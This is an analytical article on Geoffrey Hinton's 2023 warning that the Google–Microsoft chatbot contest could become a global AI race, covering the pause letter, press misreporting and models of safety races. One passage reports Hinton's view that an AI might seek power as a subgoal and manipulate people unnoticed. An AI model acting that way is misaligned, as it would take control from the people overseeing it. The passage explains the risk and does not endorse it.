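# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 warning that the Google–Microsoft chatbot race could become a global race

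## The contest between Google and Microsoft before May 2023

On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of artificial intelligence. According to the reporter, Cade Metz, Hinton thought the chatbot contest between Google and Microsoft might be impossible to stop. He expected it to grow into a global race that could be halted only by global regulation binding AI companies in all the leading countries. In an AI race, companies or states speed up AI development because they fear a rival will get ahead, which is roughly what Google and Microsoft had been doing for the five months before the interview.

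Hinton was 75 and had worked on neural networks since 1972, when he arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student. Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units, and they learn by changing the strengths of the connections. In the 1980s Hinton helped to introduce backpropagation, a training method that calculates which small change to each connection would bring the network's answer closer to the right one. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built an image-recognition network that won over much of the field. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Google bought their start-up the next year for $44 million. Hinton also shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He told an interviewer for the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had worked for Google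 "half time, from 2013 to 2023". Sutskever had become chief scientist at OpenAI, the company whose chatbot upset Google's plans.

### Why Google held its chatbots back

Google had the technology first. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, a network design that compares the words of a text with one another to work out how they relate. ChatGPT uses that design, as did Meena, an earlier chatbot inside Google that Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, had started as a side project. Google reported in a 2020 research paper that it had trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Mustafa Suleyman, later the head of AI at Microsoft, called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *LaMDA was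 ChatGPT before ChatGPT*.

*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Fox Business, gives the fullest account of why nobody outside Google could use the chatbot. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to let outside researchers try it, then to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later to release a public demonstration. Executives turned them down several times, at least once because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. In May 2021, Google showed the public only two prerecorded conversations, in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two men to stay but would not promise them a release. They left late that year and founded a chatbot company, Character.

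Google's caution about chatbots came partly from Microsoft's experience with Tay, a chatbot it put on Twitter in March 2016. Users goaded Tay into posting racist messages and praising Hitler. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported that Microsoft took it down within 24 hours and apologised. In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, told Kantrowitz that the memory of Tay and a general worry about public relations were the main things holding LaMDA back. Nemade said that people at OpenAI hardly cared about bad press, and that they released products and then fixed them with users' help.

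Google had also faced controversy over its AI work. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In 2022 the company fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had published conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. Lemoine told the *Journal* that Google had been considering a release at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea once his claims caused trouble inside the company.

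A Google spokesman explained the company's caution by pointing to the gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls". O'Brien (2023) later quoted the remark in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*. The novelist Robin Sloan, who had tested a writing tool based on LaMDA and found it of little use, believed the caution was sincere.

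Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that Google had kept the technology to itself both because it feared for its reputation and because it knew there could be bad consequences. He added that this could only work while there was a single leader, according to Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, a machine transcript of the talk. Either motive would have led Google to hold back as long as no rival released anything, so its conduct up to November 2022 can't show which one drove it. Its conduct in the months after that is better evidence.

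### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly in reaction to Google's growing influence in AI. At the end of November 2022, four weeks after Ghahramani's interview, OpenAI released ChatGPT free online, and millions of people tried it. In December, Pichai issued a "code red" directive to counter Microsoft, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*. In January 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an extended partnership in which Microsoft would invest billions of dollars in OpenAI and build its technology into Microsoft products. By the end of that month, the press had obtained an internal Google memo with instructions for one of the company's AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT".

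Google responded on 6 February, choosing the day before a Microsoft event to announce Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA that it meant to release widely within weeks. At its event on 7 February, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. On 8 February Google showed more of Bard in Paris, at an event it said it had originally scheduled to talk about regional search features.

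Neither product was ready, and both companies' previews contained factual errors. A week after the Bard announcement, Vint Cerf, Google's chief internet evangelist, and John Hennessy, the chairman of its parent company Alphabet, explained at a conference why chatbots weren't ready for general use, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Microsoft had more serious problems, as users got inaccurate and sometimes disturbing replies from Bing. The journalist Kevin Roose recalled on On the Media's *I, Robot* that the chatbot "kept telling me that it was in love with me". Microsoft called the new Bing a work in progress and limited the length of conversations.

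Google went ahead anyway and opened Bard to a limited number of users on 21 March. It told the *Journal* that, given the excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google had earlier kept Meena from outsiders because it fell short of the company's principles. The timing of the change is hard to explain without Microsoft, though Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, which may also have contributed. Nemade was convinced that Google would have kept holding the technology back if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act.

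In June 2023, Will Knight of *WIRED* spoke of a "great panic inside Google" on On Point's radio programme *The Microsoft-Google AI war*. The presenter read from an internal email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, who thought it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Schillace argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the margin is sometimes a matter of weeks. Dina Bass, who covered Microsoft for Bloomberg, had heard a more modest view from the company, that an early lead was not permanent. But she agreed that Microsoft was moving very fast, with a new AI product nearly every week.

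### What a chatbot could do to search

Google's alarm is easier to understand given its dependence on search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Advertisers pay for places among the links on a search results page in the hope of a click. A chatbot returns a written answer instead, and if that answer is good enough, the user has less reason to look at the links and the advertiser has less to pay for.

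Google risked losing advertising revenue if it added a chatbot to its search engine, and losing users to Bing if it didn't. Microsoft didn't face this dilemma, because Bing had about 2% of the search market, by Bass's figure, against roughly 80% for Google, and Microsoft earned most of its money from other products, such as workplace software, that chatbots could plausibly improve. Mistakes were also more harmful to Google, since people came to it for correct information. Google also had to consider publishers, who had long quarrelled with it over the use of their work. A program that condenses many websites into one paragraph could leave those sites without visitors, and Google executives were telling staff that any such feature must not upset website owners and should include links to the sources.

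Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, judged that ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate and out of date, and its running costs too high, to threaten Google's hold on search. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* made a similar point when ChatGPT still had no internet access and, by its own account, had no information later than 2021. The article added that Google might have to release its own chatbot if OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the internet. Microsoft supplied that connection with Bing in February. Lemoine had predicted in the same article that Google would "bite the bullet and release LaMDA" if a real threat appeared, and Google did later release it.

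Thillien may have been right about the economics, at least for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but that hardly affected the race because Google's managers were not prepared to wait and find out.

### The pause letter

On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, but most people heard of it on 29 March, when news organisations reported it.

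Its central request was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) noted that Britain had published a paper on its own approach to regulation the same day.

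During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. The rules should make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other research could continue. At the same time, the signatories wanted developers and politicians to set up new regulators, a system for tracking large concentrations of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. They cited human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos as technologies that society had already put on hold. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The signatories cited this statement and said that point had arrived.

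The letter also criticized the contest of the previous months. It described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build and release systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It called for a step back from "the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". The letter was referring to a race between laboratories and did not name any country. It also did not explain how anyone would check that a company was keeping to the limit. The Institute later suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure of how powerful a system is, which would give inspectors a quantity to check.

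The best-known signatory from within AI research was Bengio, Hinton's fellow Turing Award winner, whose institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Other signatories included Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook; Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. By August 2026, the Institute counted 31,810 signatories. Hinton did not sign, and he explained why in May 2023.

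### Hinton on CBS

By then, Hinton had spoken about the two companies. Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed him at the Vector Institute in Toronto on 1 March, three weeks after the Bing and Bard announcements, according to the programme description that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. CBS (2023) broadcast the interview on 25 March.

Much of the CBS interview was about how soon powerful AI might arrive. Hinton had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less. He would not completely rule out five. Asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed, put it somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and then said that it was "not inconceivable". According to the partial transcript in *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023* (2023), he went on to say that he was worried about a political system that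 "needs everybody to be sensible". CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In* (2023) gave more weight to another concern, that AI could give a few companies or governments enormous power.

Hinton also expected Google to be a lot more careful than Microsoft in training and presenting its AI products and in cautioning users about chatbots' answers. Prakash paraphrased this comparison in *Fortune* without quoting him, so Hinton's own phrasing may have been narrower. CBS News left it out of its article. Hinton was still working for Google, but the comparison was fair on 1 March, because Google had kept LaMDA from the public for years and Microsoft had just had to rein in Bing. When CBS broadcast the interview, Bard had been open to its first public users for four days.

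## What Hinton said in May 2023 and how it was reported

Hinton gave Metz the interview in late April 2023, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, and it appeared on 1 May. Other outlets summarised it within hours, and Hinton gave many more interviews that month. The wording below comes from those summaries and from Hinton's recorded words, not from *The New York Times*.

### Four claims and a remedy

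AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* gives the fullest second-hand account. It reports that Hinton had considered Google a "proper steward" of AI, careful about releasing anything that might cause harm, until Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing and threatened Google's main business. Google then sped up its releases, and Hinton thought the resulting contest might be impossible to stop. He expected the race to escalate worldwide unless regulation restrained it, but he doubted that regulation would work because companies and countries could develop AI in secret, which outsiders would find harder to trace than nuclear weapons work.

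PC Gamer's *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers* reported the point about secrecy more narrowly, mentioning only what companies do in secret. The difference matters for verification, or checking that a company or state is keeping to an agreed limit. A government can send inspectors into a company on its own territory, but it can't send them into another country's military laboratories without that country's consent.

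AI Business reported that Hinton's remedy was for the world's best scientists to work out how to control AI. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reports that he supported global regulation but expected scientists to find better safeguards than regulators could. If such work succeeded, it would make the race less dangerous, whoever was ahead, but wouldn't end it.

Many people who read about the interview elsewhere would have missed the argument about regulation. Prakash quoted the phrase "proper steward" in *Fortune* on the day of publication but left out both the race and the need for global rules. An Agence France-Presse story in The Vibes, *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to warn of its dangers* (2023), reported that competition was pushing companies to release AI at dangerous speeds but did not cover the rest of the argument.

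### Which words were Hinton's

AI Business printed "impossible to stop" in quotation marks, and so did 9to5Google's *Geoffrey Hinton, a ‘Godfather of AI,’ has left Google*. Engineers Ireland used nearly the same words without quotation marks, as a summary of what Hinton said. All three drew on the same newspaper article. The most likely explanation is that Metz wrote the phrase as a summary and that AI Business and 9to5Google quoted his sentence, which made the words look like Hinton's. 9to5Google also put "racing towards danger" in quotation marks, a phrase that doesn't appear in AI Business, PC Gamer or Engineers Ireland.

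The claim about global regulation has a weaker basis, since AI Business and PC Gamer both gave it only as reported speech, and in slightly different versions. AI Business wrote that the race would escalate without regulation, while PC Gamer wrote that regulation was the only way to manage it, which is less than halting it. PC Gamer also called the contest a "race to the top", and Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* called it a "technological arms race", but neither phrase should be attributed to Hinton. "Race to the top" usually means a competition that raises standards, which is close to the opposite of what worried him.

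The most widespread error was a misquotation in the Agence France-Presse story, which credited Hinton with saying that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) and South China Morning Post's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world* repeated it, so it reached readers in several countries. The words come from the pause letter, which Hinton had declined to sign. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* correctly attributed them to the letter. Perhaps the newspaper had quoted the letter in the same article as Hinton, and an agency journalist matched the phrase with the wrong speaker.

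The outlets agreed on one longer remark, that "they" shouldn't build anything bigger "until they have understood whether they can control it", but disagreed about who "they" were. Prakash took Hinton to mean companies, while The Vibes and DW took him to mean scientists. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) reported him as arguing that researchers should slow AI development until they understood the risks better. In BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, however, he expected more benefits than risks in the shorter term and added, "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff". He could have meant both, since slowing development is different from stopping it.

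Hinton complained about how his regrets were reported. According to Coconote's machine transcript, he told the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May that Metz had tried very hard to get him to say he had regrets. Hinton said he eventually admitted to "maybe slight regrets", which were then reported as regrets without the qualification. The BBC went further and wrote that he now regretted his work.

### The correction on Twitter

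On 1 May Hinton also objected on Twitter to the newspaper's account of why he had left Google. He wrote that Metz had implied he left to criticise the company, when he had actually left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said had "acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) described this as refuting parts of the newspaper's report. That is too strong, because Hinton disputed only the motive, not the account of the race. Truth or Fiction quoted his later description of the objection as "just correcting a nuance".

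He had other reasons for leaving. In *The godfather of AI*, a *Spectator* interview (Lazarus, 2023), he mentioned his age and his growing difficulty with technical work. He also wanted to escape the self-censorship that comes with working for any organisation, and to praise Google, which he thought would be more credible from outside. He told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the *Times* on 1 May. The popular story that he resigned in protest is therefore wrong. On PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he called the idea that he had left because of Google's bad conduct "more or less the opposite of the truth".

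The correction also affects how to read "proper steward". Prakash wrote that Google *has been* a proper steward, whereas AI Business reported that Hinton *had* thought so until Bing arrived, which sounds like a criticism. Hinton's tweet fits Prakash's version better. He did say repeatedly that week that Google had changed its behaviour under pressure from Microsoft, but he didn't blame Google for it.

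### The race in Hinton's own words

Lazarus met Hinton ten minutes after the news of his departure broke, so the *Spectator* interview is nearly as early as the newspaper's. Hinton praised Google for holding back its chatbots while it led the field. He said Google had to release its own once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, which had paid for the computing: "There was no choice." He also said that "There's a race going on" and that China wouldn't pause if the West did.

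Metz reported a slightly different warning, that the contest between two American companies would grow into a global race. Hinton told Lazarus on the same day that countries were already racing. He may have had two races in mind, one between companies over products and one between states over the technology, and the second would have started without Bing.

At EmTech Digital, Hinton said that in a capitalist system "you can't stop Google competing with Microsoft", and that capitalism, or competition between countries such as the United States and China, made the development of AI inevitable. Technology Times, in a partly reworded reprint of a *Guardian* interview from the same week, reported him as saying more generally that when a competitor releases something, a company can only do the same. Hinton had a small stake in the contest himself through his investment in Cohere, a company that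 builds large language models. He told the EmTech audience that he would keep the investment, partly because the people at the company were his friends.

"No choice" overstates the case. Google could have held Bard back and risked losing users to Bing, as several of its employees seemed to prefer in February. Hinton described a strong incentive, and that incentive can change if the rules change for every competitor at once.

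According to Coconote's transcript, Hinton called the years after 2017 "a holiday", because Google had developed the transformer and other new techniques but hadn't released them for people "to use and abuse". Google continued its research during those years, but no rival was close enough to force a release. Hinton didn't draw the conclusion himself, but his account implies that AI can advance without a race if one company leads or if something holds all the leaders back together. Global regulation would be one way to hold them back, and the claim that Metz reported follows naturally from the reasoning Hinton gave two days later.

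### Why he did not sign the pause letter

Hinton gave more than one reason for not signing the letter. AI Business and PC Gamer both reported, based on the *Times* interview, that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. That explains why he didn't sign in March or April, but not in May, when he was free to sign and instead began to argue against the letter.

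His main argument was that people in China wouldn't stop if people in America did. He told CNN that this was why he hadn't signed, in an interview that KTVZ carried in part. BigDATAwire's *AI Threat 'Like Nuclear Weapons,' Hinton Says* (2023) quotes his next sentence, "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it." The recorded interview thus gives in his own words the doubt about secret work that AI Business and PC Gamer had only paraphrased. He was still making the argument at the end of the month, when he said in Allyn's *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI* (2023) that the research would go ahead in China anyway because AI promised such large gains in productivity.

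He also thought nobody would give up the benefits. On PBS he listed faster reading of medical scans, better materials for solar cells, and predictions of floods and earthquakes, and said there was no way to stop the development of something so useful. At EmTech Digital he added that governments would want AI for weapons and would refuse to stop for that reason alone. He told PBS the letter was "completely unrealistic" as a request, though perhaps a sensible way to get media attention. Daniel (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* that he had used almost the same words to Reuters.

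Hinton argued against a broader proposal than the one in the letter. He described the letter to CNN as a petition "saying we should stop working on AI", but the signatories had asked only for a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems. They also wanted every key actor to take part, so an American pause that China ignored would not have met their terms. Hinton's point about verification is harder to answer, because the letter did not specify how to check compliance.

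It is less clear whether he thought stopping would be *desirable*. At EmTech Digital he said that for someone who took the danger of an AI takeover seriously, as he now did, it "might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further", but he called it "completely naive" to expect that to happen. Two days later, in *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society* (Bennett and Cuevas), he said that stopping would be a big mistake because of all the good that AI could do. The two statements are difficult to reconcile. He may have been undecided, or he may have given the benefits more weight when the interviewer had just asked about them. This made little difference to his advice, since he never thought stopping was possible.

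### Which dangers countries would cooperate on

Hinton was more hopeful about what he called the existential threat, the danger that AI becomes more intelligent than people and takes control from them. He had long thought this was 30 to 50 years away, but he told Allyn that it might now be only five. He changed his estimate partly because a large language model had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet contained far more knowledge than any one person. This suggested to him that the model had a better way of learning. Many identical copies of a model could also train on different data and share what each had learned at once.

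Hinton told the PBS NewsHour that AI might seek control as a way to achieve the goals people give it. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't make it do so. People let an AI system choose smaller goals on the way to the main one, much as someone who wants to reach the airport first looks for a taxi. More power helps with almost any goal, so a system that recognised this might try to get more. If it had learned from all the human writing about manipulation, people might not realise what it was doing.

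Hinton thought Americans, Chinese and Europeans had a reason to work together, because an AI takeover would be equally bad for all of them. He compared a takeover with nuclear war, which the Cold War powers had cooperated to prevent because it was in nobody's interest. His confidence that countries would cooperate on AI varied. On 3 May he called an agreement between the United States and China "my one hope". On PBS, on 9 May, he said that companies and countries would collaborate, and a moment later that it "should be possible" to get them to.

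On PBS, Hinton said that cooperation would be harder on all the other dangers. His examples show why, because somebody gains from each. He wanted governments to treat unlabelled AI videos like counterfeit money, with ten-year prison sentences, but said that some politicians "would like to lose democracy". Unemployment could make the rich richer. He told the NewsHour that some defence departments would like AI that kills people of a particular kind, so nobody could expect them all to build AI that is kind to everyone.

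The nuclear comparison helps explain how Hinton could call a pause hopeless and still expect cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons for decades while they worked to avoid a nuclear war. In the same way, countries could share methods for keeping AI under control while their companies kept competing. Such an agreement would need little verification, because a country that hid its AI projects would still want to control them. Sharing methods also fits the remedy AI Business reported, in which scientists do most of the work. On PBS, Hinton said that researchers at the companies were better placed than governments to learn how to control superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks), because they could run small experiments on it as they built it.

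But the comparison with nuclear war is weaker where a government believes it can build superintelligence first and stay in charge of it. Such a government has strong reason to hurry even though it also wants to avoid a takeover, whereas nobody could hope to come out ahead in a full nuclear war.

Hinton's practical proposal has a similar difficulty. He told PBS that about 99 percent of the money went into developing AI and 1 percent into addressing its dangers, and that the split should be closer to even. Yet a company that moved half its budget to safety would fall behind a rival that didn't, for the same reason he said Google had no choice about releasing its chatbot. If that reasoning is right, companies won't make the change one at a time. They would need a rule that bound all of them and some way to check that they followed it.

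## How the warning was used and disputed

### The warning in the newspapers

Naughton's (2023) column about Hinton's departure, *Careful what you wish for*, appeared in the *Guardian Weekly* of 12 May. Another version took its headline from the warning: "A race it might be impossible to stop". The headline included the cautious "might" but omitted the speaker and any remedy, so a view that Metz had attributed to Hinton read like a plain description of the industry.

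The Washington Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google to warn of risks* had "tech arms race" in its full headline, but in the article the newspaper mentioned the race in its own voice and did not attribute the observation to Hinton. It added Amazon to Google and Microsoft, and left out Hinton's fear that the race could become global, his doubt that it could be stopped, and his call for global regulation. "Arms race" also suggests competition between governments, but the only foreign government in the article was China's, which was drafting rules to make chatbots follow socialist ideology.

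John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford's Institute of Ethics in AI wrote in *The Sunday Times* on 7 May that Hinton felt the race to release chatbots was irresponsible "given the absence of suitable regulatory controls". This turned his prediction into a complaint about missing law. The complaint is at least partly their own, because Hinton had said that same week that Google had acted very responsibly, and he expected more from scientists than from regulators. The professors also objected to the idea that nobody could stop AI. They argued that people have choices everywhere, from buying a robot companion to signing a treaty, and that companies shouldn't present themselves as "playthings of inexorable market forces". Hinton's remark that Google had no choice is close to the view they objected to.

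They thought courts could deal with much of AI under existing principles, by holding its users, makers or sellers responsible, and they feared that the European Union's proposed AI Act would prove too complex. But they thought the race between states needed a new global system, similar to nuclear arms control. They admitted that a state which slowed down for ethical reasons might give its rivals "a devastating advantage". They suggested that the leading democracies agree on guidelines first, and then see how far they had to dilute them to bring in China. They did not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

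Similar arguments predate Hinton's warning. In April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth urged AI companies to slow the global race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and to accept some government oversight, according to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). Academic models of AI races are older still. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists Hinton among researchers worried about AGI, but cites a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement rather than his interview. So a similar argument made after May 2023 isn't evidence that its author took it from Hinton.

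### One premise, opposite conclusions

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in September 2023 that no company could pause alone. Hinton had made the same point about Google, and Tegmark added the policy conclusion that governments had to act.

The same reasoning can support the opposite policy when the competitors are countries rather than companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

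Both arguments rest on the premise that anyone who slows down alone will fall behind. They differ because Congress can bind Google and Microsoft with one law, while no authority can bind both the United States and China. Hinton himself thought that China would ignore a pause, but he still hoped for an agreement. His premise supports deregulation only if no agreement is possible and if ordinary safety rules, which fall far short of a pause, would make a country lose its lead.

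### How real the race with China is

American companies were arguing that regulation would help China well before Hinton's interview. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The article also cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen's firm said that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

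The argument could be correct even if it serves the companies making it, so the evidence about China matters more than their motives. Transformer points out that China's main national plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI applications through industry. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

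The case against a Chinese *state* race to AGI looks fairly strong, although China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But that case doesn't show that Chinese companies would stop development while American ones paused, which is closer to what Hinton had claimed. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, so their lower spending may reflect limited supply more than limited ambition.

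Talk of a race can also make agreement harder. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 plan for AI, which opens by stating that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one anecdote, but it describes a plausible way for talk of a race to push two countries into racing.

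### What deregulation would win

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the rivalry is real and asks what a country would gain by dropping its safety rules. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first improves security more than hasty deployment harms it.

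Abiri's best evidence challenges the idea that the winner of a race would gain a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on competing models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the quick catch-up to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. If a lead lasts only months, he argues, a country is accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

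Test scores can converge because the best models already answer nearly every question correctly, so such figures may understate the leader's advantage. Even a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow developers down is more indirect, as much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. Still, he needs only one of the three assumptions to fail, and the one about a lasting lead looks doubtful.

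He finds a narrower version of the same policy in Beijing. In 2023 China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, though it kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Chinese leaders also describe AI as an area of great-power competition. This fits Transformer's account if China is competing over AI as an industry without making AGI its goal.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further and denied, in July 2025, that a race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies released their models for anyone to download, none of which the two writers would expect in a real race. But they counted an actor as racing only if its main aim was to reach AGI before its competitors. Google's hurry to release Bard wouldn't meet that narrow definition,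 though it was the kind of race Hinton had described.

The two philosophers represent the usual case for racing with a small table of payoffs. If neither country races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. They argue that racing brings several separate risks of catastrophe, so they lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3.

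The philosophers conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and still beats it if the rival races (1 against 0). In the revised table, a government would therefore lose nothing by racing. The philosophers tell readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but this problem depends only on the order. They also note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would change the order, but they leave this out of the figures.

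Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. Racing could convince the rival that it has to race too, making the prediction of a race self-fulfilling. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

### When safety wins without a regulator

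Hinton reportedly claimed that only global regulation could halt the race. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a model that can test part of this claim, whether competing developers ever choose safety without a regulator. Two developers work through a series of steps towards a large final prize and earn a small income at each step. A safe developer follows safety procedures, which cost money and time. An unsafe developer skips them and moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. A third kind starts out safe, then copies what its rival did in the previous step. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better, and the model calculates which behaviour becomes common.

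When the prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, the result depends on two thresholds for *p*. If *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, developers as a group do better when everyone is safe. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). This second threshold is higher because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, *s* = 1.5 and the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. This example assumes a prize worth 100 and ignores the small income from each step. The model measures payoffs per unit of time, so finishing 1.5 times as fast raises the prize's value to 150, or 75 each if two unsafe developers share it. Multiplying by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the following payoffs.

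| Disaster risk *p* | Each, if both are safe | Each, if both are unsafe | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Safe developer against an unsafe one | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 | Safe |

When cutting corners has a 0.9 chance of ruining a developer, safe behavior spreads without regulation. At a risk of 0.6, both developers would be better off safe, but each gains by cutting corners whatever the other does, so they end up with payoffs of 30 instead of 50. Regulation helps at any risk between 0.33 and 0.78. At 0.2, both do better by taking the risk, and a rule that forced them to be safe would reduce their payoffs from 60 to 50. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation does harm in such cases.

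Hinton's claim is too strong as a general rule, but the exception is narrow. Developers restrain themselves only if the probability that carelessness would ruin them is at least 0.78. With five teams, that threshold rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that cuts corners and wins.

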